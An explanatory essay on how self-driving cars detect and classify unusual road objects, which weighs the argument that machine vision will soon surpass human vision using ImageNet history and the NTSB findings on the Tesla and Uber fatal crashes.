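# How well self-driving cars recognise unusual objects, and whether machine vision will soon surpass human vision

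## How a self-driving car recognises objects, and what the argument claims

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Its perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the lane runs, what else is on the road and how fast each thing is moving. Engineers train this system on recorded driving in which people have labelled the cars, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, and it recognises these common objects well. It does worse with unusual objects, which here means objects that are rare in the training data or absent from it, even if they look ordinary to a person. For example, the system may have no category for a mattress on a motorway.

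The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, counted road debris as a factor in more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) cite those figures in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* to explain why they built a test of road hazards. People did practically all the driving in those years, so the figures are also evidence that human drivers hit things.

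The consequences of missing an object depend on the kind of car. In a car with driver assistance, a human driver must supervise and take over when needed. In a driverless car, nobody on board is responsible for driving, though the car may request advice from people elsewhere, which is called remote assistance.

Some writers expect self-driving cars to overcome their weakness at recognising unusual objects. They argue that machine recognition improves quickly once it is basically competent, and so will soon exceed human performance. Judging this rapid-improvement argument requires distinguishing between detecting that something is there, recognising what it is, and deciding what to do about it, because the word "recognise" is often used for all three.

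### An armchair in the lane

If an armchair falls off a lorry into the lane ahead, a well-equipped robotaxi can detect it with several kinds of sensor. Waymo (2024), the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones on its sixth-generation system, with a range of up to 500 metres. In February 2026, the company announced driverless operation with that system in *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (Waymo, 2026).

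Cameras record colour, texture and fine detail, which supply most of the evidence that an object is a chair. They do not measure distance, so a camera system must estimate it by comparing either views from slightly different positions or successive frames, as Andrew Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Low sun, oncoming headlights and darkness degrade the picture, and at night a dark, unreflective chair may hardly show. Recognition software can also mistake pictures for real objects, as it did with images of cyclists on the back of a van in a case shown in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors*.

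Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. It supplies its own light, so night and glare make little difference. The points show the chair's position and rough shape, but there are few of them. Nekrasov and colleagues drove a car with a 128-beam lidar towards objects they had placed on quiet roads, including a computer monitor and things as large as a chair or a surfboard. A typical object returned fewer than 50 points on average. Because the beams spread both sideways and vertically, a chair twice as far away returns roughly a quarter of the points. Rain, snow and fog also block some of the pulses. Danny Atsmon, head of the simulation firm Cognata, told MIT Technology Review that lidar also fails to register glass and cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

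Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Fog that stops the other two sensors barely affects it. Its picture is coarse, and according to Atsmon it mainly detects metal, so an armchair made of wood and foam probably returns a weak echo.

The industry has argued for years over whether a car needs all these sensors. Tesla built its system around cameras, reasoning that people drive by sight and that road signs and signals are designed to be seen. In an August post on its lessons from more than 200 million miles of driving, Waymo (2026) argues that lidar provides the geometry of a scene and cameras its meaning, and that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale. Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions. For the armchair, at least, using both sensors makes sense, because lidar is better at detecting it and cameras are better at recognising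 it.

The software then works in stages. Detection picks out a patch of pixels or a cluster of points as an object separate from its background, and classification labels it. Many models do both at once by labelling every pixel or point, a task called segmentation. Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, which lets the system determine that the chair is standing still. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and a speed. The stages have to finish quickly. Nekrasov and colleagues scored their models on objects within 50 metres, a distance a car covers in 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h.

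The harm a wrong label does depends on the label. If the system labels the chair "pedestrian", the prediction stage will allow for it stepping sideways, and the car will probably slow down and give it room. If the system labels it "car", the planner may wait behind it for it to drive off. Neither mistake need cause a collision. The label "road" is much worse, because the planner then has no object to avoid.

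Some cars don't have separate stages that an engineer can inspect. Miller contrasts Waymo, which keeps its perception and planning networks distinct, with Tesla, whose network turns camera images into driving commands. An end-to-end model like Tesla's may have no stage that shows how the system classified the chair. If the car brakes, it might be responding to the chair or to a shadow beside it.

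### Why the chair becomes "road"

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar model labelling an armchair on the road as part of the road surface. The model is a closed-set recogniser, which means it must assign every input to one of the classes it was trained to recognise and has no option for "none of these".

The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. For each input the network produces a raw score per known class. Then, as Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, explain for image classifiers, it typically applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, and from these it assigns a single class. For a class with raw score z, the formula is

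probability = e^z ÷ (the sum of e^z over all known classes)

In a toy model with three classes, the armchair might get raw scores of 2.0 for road, 1.0 for car and 0.1 for pedestrian. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, which add up to 11.212. Dividing each by that sum gives 66% road, 24% car and 10% pedestrian. The shares add up to 100% for any input, so nothing is left for "unknown".

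Softmax also uses only the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 10 from every score, to give −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, still produces 66%, 24% and 10%. An input that fits all three classes badly can therefore get the same percentages as one that fits them well.

Models often classify a strange object with high confidence rather than giving a hesitant answer such as 66%. If the road score had been 6.0 instead of 2.0, the model would have classified the chair as road with 99% confidence. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the lidar models they tested tended to assign unknown objects to known classes with high confidence. This is also a problem for remote assistance, because a confident wrong answer gives the car no cue to request help.

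Li and colleagues attribute the label "road" to an imbalance in lidar data, in which surfaces such as road and buildings account for most of the points and bicycles for few. Models trained on such data tend to favour the most common classes. One fix is to add a class called "other", but it needs training examples, and the leftover objects in existing datasets are mostly rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. Li and colleagues warn that a model can just memorise those. The alternative is to compute an anomaly score, which measures how unlike the known classes an input appears. Much of the research on unknown objects concerns how to do that well.

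The armchair example from Li and colleagues also shows that software can miss an object even when lidar pulses hit it. Miller makes the common claim that lidar and radar detect physical objects regardless of how often the system has encountered them before. This is true of the laser pulses, which bounce off an armchair as readily as off a car, but software still has to decide whether those few dozen points belong to an object or to the tarmac under it. In the armchair example, it got this wrong. A system can guard against this error by separately checking for anything that sticks up from the ground, whatever its label. However, Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground from a point cloud are noisy and miss many of the smaller objects.

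### Four kinds of difficulty

Engineers call situations like the armchair "edge cases", a term that suggests something rare and extreme. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, prefers to define an edge case as anything the training data lacks or under-represents. Examples include heavy parkas in summer and ice-cream trucks in winter. Under this definition, something can be an edge case even if it is common and people wouldn't find it strange.

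The definition is useful because it makes "unusual" depend on a particular system and its training. Koopman also holds that any mistake not due to an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, though he acknowledges that some people object. This seems too strong. A model can fail on things it was shown many times, through poor design or bad luck, and if every such error counts as an edge case, the claim that edge cases cause the errors is true by definition. The narrower definition is enough here, and it covers several different difficulties.

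The armchair is the simplest of these examples, an object missing from the training data. Nekrasov and colleagues chose objects that did not belong to any class in the training data.

A known object can also look unfamiliar. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Every such system has a "pedestrian" class, but the failure still put at risk the people most likely to be standing in a road.

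A car can also meet known objects in an unfamiliar combination. Koopman's example is a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which any good training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The car can label all three objects correctly and still do the wrong thing, because the meaning of the scene has changed. Huang and colleagues make a related distinction with a fallen tree. Its class, vegetation, is familiar, and only its position across the road is abnormal.

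Degraded sensing differs from all of these because the object itself may be ordinary. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Miller treats the crashes as evidence of what cameras cannot do. Hardware may help here where a better recogniser would not. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes automated cleaning and heating elements that keep the sensors clear. A second type of sensor can also compensate when the first is impaired.

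### The rapid-improvement argument

The argument seems to have no canonical text. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Machine recognition has improved steadily.
2. Where machines reached a beginner's level at a task, they soon passed the experts.
3. Recognition for driving is at or near that level.
4. So machine recognition for driving will soon exceed that of people, on unusual objects too.

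In *Computers win the race*, the economist Arnold Kling comes closest to stating the core of the argument. He starts from chess, where human partners had stopped adding anything to the best programs. He writes that whenever a computer gets close to human capability at something, one should bet on it becoming much better within a few years, because people improve slowly and computers improve fast. He gives this as his reason for being bullish on self-driving cars.

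Another economist, John Quiggin, reached a similar conclusion from the history of consumer technology. Watches, publishing and cameras all went digital, and the digital version of each eventually beat its rival on almost every count. In *The IT revolution comes to transport*, Quiggin (2017) thought it safe to predict that self-driving vehicles would "quite soon" be safer than all but the best human drivers. In *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020), he wrote that if fully driverless operation succeeded, even in easy conditions, the rest was "a matter of time". Writing at Vox, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was more cautious. He conceded that there was not yet enough data to compare computers with human drivers, but thought it likely that the software would keep getting better while the drivers would not (quoted in Joseph, 2017, *Self driving cars*).

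Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that a working self-driving system would beat "the best human" because its eight cameras look in every direction at once. Fox Business reported this view in *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, and he was still making the argument in AI Magazine (2025). Eight cameras cover more of the road than two eyes, but the extra views don't add to the classes of object that a recogniser can name. They therefore help much less with an armchair straight ahead than with a cyclist coming up from behind.

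The argument depends most on its second premise, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. AI Impacts, a group that collects historical data on machine progress, looked at ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports that programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only 3 more to reach that of a trained one. Three years fits the premise's "soon", but AI Impacts also found that the climb from beginner to the top took about 20 years in StarCraft, over 30 in Go and around 50 in chess.

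Kling could reply that he was talking about machines close to human capability, which is a stricter condition than beating a beginner. That is fair, but it makes the third premise harder to establish. Chess players range from novices to grandmasters, whereas nearly every adult driver is already an expert at seeing that there is a chair in the road, and a machine has to be near that expert level before the bet applies. Quiggin came to think he had gone wrong at about this point. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), he called his enthusiasm "massively premature" and wrote that the early successes had solved only the easiest part of the problem.

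Kling compared the computer to a creature gaining on a runner, which will obviously overtake the runner if it keeps up its speed. A commenter under Kling's post illustrated the general worry with a creature climbing a hill towards someone at the top, covering half the remaining distance each minute. It gets more than 99% of the way in seven minutes but never arrives. Which comparison is right depends on what limits the machine. If the limit is computing power, which keeps getting cheaper, Kling's is better. If the limit is that nobody knows how brains cope so easily with messy and unexpected situations, we can infer little about the last stretch from fast early progress.

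The conclusion's claim that this will hold "on unusual objects too" needs separate support, and neither Kling nor Quiggin offers any. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, came closest to doing so at a company event in 2019. In remarks that Miller quotes, he argued that the approach can work with a sufficiently capable network and a sufficiently large and varied dataset of the weird things that happen on roads. On this view, cars in the fleet encounter unusual objects, engineers add them to the training data, and the next version can recognise them. Koopman doubts that this process ever catches up, because the supply of rare situations, known as the long tail, is effectively infinite.

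### What "exceed" could mean

The conclusion is also vague about which measure of human vision machines are supposed to surpass. It could be a labelling score, the share of test images that a model names correctly. ImageNet measures this, and it is the easiest measure to compare with people. The score is an average, so if one object in a thousand is unusual, a model that gets every unusual object wrong and everything else right still scores 99.9%.

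Surpassing human vision could mean missing fewer hazards, which is closer to what Nekrasov and colleagues set out to test. In that case, the system doesn't have to name the object correctly. Flagging an armchair in the lane as an unknown object does what a driver needs, and calling it a parked car is arguably enough.

Surpassing human vision could also mean having fewer crashes. Miller cites Waymo's own figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. That figure reflects much besides recognition. Software does not drink, text or fall asleep, and a cautious planning system can compensate for mediocre recognition by slowing the car whenever the scene is unclear. So a car could crash far less often than people do and still be worse at identifying what is lying in the road.

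The claim also depends on which human the car is compared with. Quiggin's forecast allowed that the best drivers might stay ahead. Musk has promised both a car "dramatically safer than the average person" and one better than the best driver. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is much easier than recognising objects better than a sober adult who is looking at the road.

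## Image recognition passes the human score on ImageNet, 2010 to 2015

In 2015 researchers reported that software had scored higher than a person at labelling photographs from ImageNet. This supports the second premise of the rapid-improvement argument, but only for the labelling score.

### How the contest worked

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe the contest they ran every year from 2010, using part of the ImageNet collection. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs from the web, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. The program then classified new photographs, 100,000 in most years, whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

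A photograph could show several of the classes, but the organisers could afford to label only one. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not know which of the two they wanted. They therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted it as right if any of the five matched the label. This gives the top-5 error:

top-5 error = photographs with no matching guess ÷ all photographs

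A program with an error of 5% thus failed on 5,000 of the 100,000 test photographs.

At first the organisers also calculated an error score that penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. It ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler score, so they dropped it in 2012. That year they also replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test finer distinctions.

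### From 28.2% to 3.57%

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training photographs) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% |

The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed feature detectors to process each photograph and a statistical classifier to choose its class. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the picture and passes the results through further layers of filters. The network learns from the labelled photographs what those filters should respond to. The 2012 runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks.

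The lowest error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by a further 9.4 points the next year, which would have taken almost four years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, estimates that the jump equalled three years of earlier progress, or six if progress is measured by the inverse of the error rate. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only two previous contests.

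The later gains came largely from deeper networks, which have more layers, but for a while adding layers seemed to have stopped helping. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that a 30-layer network had an error of 16.6%, against 13.3% for a 14-layer one. They made their networks wider instead.

Ten months later the same four researchers had found a way round the problem. As He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, a deeper network should never do worse in principle, because the extra layers could just pass their input along unchanged. In practice, training failed to find that solution. So they added a shortcut around every few layers, which carries the input x forward and adds it to whatever those layers compute, F(x):

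output = F(x) + x

With shortcuts, the layers only have to produce zero to leave the input unchanged, which is easier to learn. Going from 18 layers to 34 raised the error on a single guess from 27.9% to 28.5% without shortcuts, but lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0% with them. The full network, ResNet, had 152 layers and a top-5 error of 4.49% on the photographs set aside for development. A combination of six networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57% on the test photographs.

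This episode supports the optimists. Researchers lacked an idea rather than computing power, and they found it within a year. But this is only one case, and nobody could have known in February how long that would take.

### Where the human score came from

The human score that these networks passed came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who later ran AI at Tesla. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he describes how he produced it while working in the Stanford lab that organised the contest. He first considered hiring online workers or students, then held a labelling session with his labmates. They found the task too hard, and got 13% to 15% of the photographs wrong even after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 classes to about 100.

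Karpathy practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, with 13 example pictures beside each class name. His error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

Karpathy could make mistakes even though people had supplied the labels, because his task was harder than theirs. They looked at a picture that a search engine had returned for "Border terrier" and answered yes or no, whereas he had to pick "Border terrier" from 1,000 possibilities.

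A second annotator did much worse. Russakovsky and colleagues report that this person practised on 100 photographs, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, while GoogLeNet's error on those 258 was 5.8%. Almost half of the annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right class was on the list. However, the two annotators tended to make different mistakes. Of the 204 photographs that both labelled, only five (2.4%) were mislabelled by both. GoogLeNet's error on the same 204 was 4.9%.

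The only figures for people with no training come from an informal test in which AI Impacts staff and a few friends used Karpathy's labelling page. The five participants labelled 74% to 89% of the photographs correctly, with a median of 81% (an error rate of 19%). They were not a random sample, and each spent as long on the task as their patience allowed.

Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted Karpathy's mistakes and GoogLeNet's by cause. The main causes were these:

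| Cause | GoogLeNet (about 102 mistakes) | Karpathy (about 76 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Object small or thin | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter had changed colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other likeness | 6 | 0 |
| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Did not think of the class | not applicable | 18 |
| Too few example pictures | not applicable | 4 |

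About 50 of Karpathy's 76 mistakes, the last three rows, came from not knowing the breeds or the list, rather than from failing to see what was in the picture. Without those mistakes his error would have been about 1.7%, while removing GoogLeNet's breed mistakes would only have lowered its error to 6.3%. This calculation favours people, because it leaves out what they were bad at. But drivers need to see small objects, and they don't need to know the breed of a dog in the road. GoogLeNet missed an ant on a stem and a pair of sunglasses on a standing person. People often work out what such things are from the surroundings, for instance by guessing that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are a quill.

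### Fourteen years, then three

AI Impacts based its figures of 14 years and 3 years on these scores. The 14 years run from LeNet, an early convolutional network from 1998, to AlexNet, which passed the median untrained person in 2012. The 3 years run from AlexNet to ResNet, which passed Karpathy. Scores kept improving for at least another five years, but more slowly.

The 14-year figure is the less reliable one, because AI Impacts says it does not know when the first image classifiers appeared, and LeNet never entered the contest, which began in 2010.

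The three-year figure also depends on who counts as a beginner. The 2011 winner narrowly beat the weakest of the five people, who had an error rate of 26%, but no winner beat the strongest, who had an error rate of 11%, until 2014. The step from beginner to Karpathy's level therefore took between one and four years, depending on the person. Even four years is short, so the premise holds on this check.

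The interval is less impressive because the two human levels are so close. Karpathy calls the whole undertaking a "week-long exercise". A chess player needs years to get from beginner to expert, so a machine has more to learn between those two levels. On ImageNet, much of the difference was memorising breeds and class names, which a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs is very well placed to do.

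The slowdown after 2015 is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the remaining photographs were much harder, or that an error rate of 3.57% left little room for improvement. Some labels were wrong too, about five in the 1,500 that Karpathy worked through, and researchers later set out to correct them.

### Was this better than human vision?

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*. They believed they were the first to beat the human error of 5.1%. In the same month, *Batch Normalization*, a paper on a faster way to train networks, reported 4.82% and also claimed to exceed human raters.

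Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday things that people recognise easily. In online discussions early that year, some people thought machine vision was almost solved and expected computers to overtake humans on every visual task within a few years. One of them extrapolated the trend to predict an error of 3% at the 2015 contest, which was close to the actual result. Sceptics answered that most of the networks' mistakes on this test were failures of vision, whereas most of people's mistakes had other causes.

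Karpathy objected to the idea of a single human level. "Human accuracy is not a point", he wrote in an update that February, because people can be more accurate if they make more effort. His labmates, who had little training or patience, had error rates of up to 15%. He guessed that a team of dedicated experts might get down to 3%, or perhaps 2% at best. This was speculation, since nobody had assembled such a team, but if he was right, even ResNet had not passed the best that people could do.

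His score was also less exact than the claims implied. With 1,500 photographs, chance alone could easily have moved his 5.1% error anywhere between about 4.0% and 6.2%. Both February results fall well inside that range, so they were closer to matching his score than beating it. ResNet's 3.57% error falls below it, so ResNet did beat him. The machines were also faster, as Karpathy sometimes needed several minutes to identify a single dog, bird or monkey.

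The choice of classes matters just as much. The 1,000 classes included 120 breeds of dog, so the test rewarded knowledge that few people have. In 2012 the organisers dropped an error measure that would have given only a small penalty for confusing two terriers. Dropping it was reasonable for a contest between programs, since their ranking was the same without it. It might have made more difference to a contest between a program and a person, because the person often confused breeds.

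Critics complained at the time that the objects in ImageNet's photographs were mostly large and central. Russakovsky and colleagues replied that the 537 classes with the smallest objects were comparable with an older, respected benchmark. But in the average class, the labelled object still filled 35.8% of the picture. By comparison, an armchair one metre wide and 50 metres ahead takes up less than 2% of the width of the image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view.

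Programs in the labelling contest could also rely on every picture containing something on the list, whereas a perception system has to find out whether anything is there. The organisers ran a separate contest for that, in which programs had to find and name every object from 200 classes. They scored it by average precision (AP), the share of a program's detections that are correct, averaged over all detection rates. The best score rose quickly, from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, partly because of more training data, but it remained far below the labelling scores. The comparison with people covered only labelling.

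The top-5 error is also lenient because it allows five guesses, while a car has to act on one interpretation of the scene. Kaiming He and colleagues found that ResNet's error with one guess was 19.4%, more than four times its error with five. Part of that gap comes from pictures with several objects, where the first guess may correctly name an object other than the labelled one. The measure also counted all mistakes equally. Calling a Border terrier a Norfolk terrier raised the error as much as calling a pedestrian a shadow would have, so a low error could not show that dangerous mistakes were rare.

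The contest offered hardly any evidence about how well machines recognise unusual objects. Every test photograph belonged to one of the 1,000 classes, and from 2012 each class had at least 732 training photographs. A program that could recognise only those classes could therefore have scored 100%. The nearest things to unusual objects were familiar ones shown in an unfamiliar form, such as a plush toy, or from an odd angle. GoogLeNet did worse than Karpathy on these, but he was still impressed, and wrote that the network was confident and correct unless a picture was irregular or tricky in some way.

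## The first fatal crashes and the arithmetic of rare objects, 2016 to 2018

In May 2016, five months after ResNet's winning score on ImageNet, a Tesla in Florida drove under a lorry crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both crashes. Neither crash involved anything a person would find strange. The Uber car detected Herzberg almost six seconds before it hit her.

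### Under a lorry in Florida

The Tesla was heading east on a highway near Williston with Autopilot switched on, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the Tesla's lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), where the limit was 65 mph, and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate.

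According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so. Slides by NHTSA (2018), the road-safety regulator, describe Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways, where side roads do not cross the traffic, but they did cross it on this highway. The system was therefore not built to handle the crossing truck, which is a different problem from such trucks being too rare to appear in the training data.

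The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, the Tesla driver was ultimately responsible for seeing the lorry.

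The same kind of crash happened again less than three years later, in March 2019, when a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, struck a semitrailer crossing its lanes. Autopilot was on and the driver died, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). By then the industry knew about crossing lorries, so a lack of examples is a poor explanation for the second death.

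### Six seconds in Tempe

The Tempe car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software did all the driving on a mapped route, while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk.

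NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from the data it recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
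| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer round her; suppresses braking for one second |
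| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) on impact. It had slowed a little before then, but only because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

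Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions, which would have shown Herzberg crossing the road. A single position does not show which way something is moving, so the software treated her as stationary after most of the changes. When a label lasted long enough to predict movement, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

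The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even the correct label might not have been enough. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their measured speed, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. NTSB's explanation of the missing label is not entirely consistent. In one passage, NTSB attributes it to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking. The second account seems more likely, since Uber would hardly have written rules for pedestrians away from crosswalks if the system could never label anyone there.

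### Design choices after the mistake

The crash was avoidable even though the software mislabelled Herzberg. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. The radar had detected Herzberg at about 107 metres. Ignoring any processing delay, the car could just have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly as late as 2.5 seconds before impact.

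The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within those limits. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to use maximum braking only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only reduce the speed of impact.

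The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable, since the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system was also rated for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have begun.

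After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case, because Uber's engineers already knew this crash in detail, but it does show that they could fix the problem without new sensors.

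### The person who was supposed to be watching

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact.

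The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had gone from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed as further factors Arizona's light oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

A police test four nights after the crash also allows a rough comparison with human vision. Police put an officer in dark clothes beside the road with a bicycle, while another officer drove the same SUV towards her. The driver could see her when the car was 637 feet (194 metres) from the impact site, almost twice the distance at which Uber's radar had detected Herzberg. But the driver was travelling at only 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid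 the crash or reduce its severity.

The car's forward video was a poor guide to what a person could have seen. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than a dashboard recording suggested. Lidar had detected her more than three seconds before she became visible on the video. That was early enough, but the software never correctly identified her.

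Koopman (2018) argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, that people were drawing the wrong lessons from the Tempe crash. He thought pedestrians in the road, failures of immature technology and lapses by a lone operator were to be expected, so a company testing on public roads had to make sure its safety drivers stayed alert. This rule is sensible for testing but does not help a driverless car.

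### Would more driving have helped?

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, which could be as much as 560,000 miles. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber used moving dummies to train operators for them. Despite this experience, Uber had not changed the software to allow for people who might cross away from a crosswalk.

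Suppose, though, that a company fixes every kind of hazard the first time one of its cars meets it, which is a generous version of Karpathy's plan for training on what the fleet finds. How quickly its cars become safer then depends on how many kinds of hazard there are and how often each occurs.

Start with 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles on average. These frequencies, like the others below, are illustrative and not measured. Together the kinds produce 10,000 hazards in 10 million miles, so a car meets one every 1,000 miles. The chance that a particular kind has still not appeared after N miles is

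(1 − 1/10,000,000)^N ≈ e^(−N/10,000,000)

After 10 million miles, the unseen share is e^(−1), or 37%. About 3,700 kinds are still unseen, and the car meets one of them about every 2,700 miles (1,000 ÷ 0.37). After 30 million miles, the unseen share is e^(−3), or 5%, and the car meets an unseen kind about every 20,000 miles. After 100 million miles, there is probably no unseen kind left. In a world like this, the optimists would be right that collecting data solves the problem.

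Koopman's slides show how the result changes when there are more kinds of surprise. In both of his examples, a car has one unsafe surprise per million miles, and the company tests it for a billion miles, roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world. He derived this distance from an assumed rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. The American death rate in 2013 was close to that, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to the research institute RAND.

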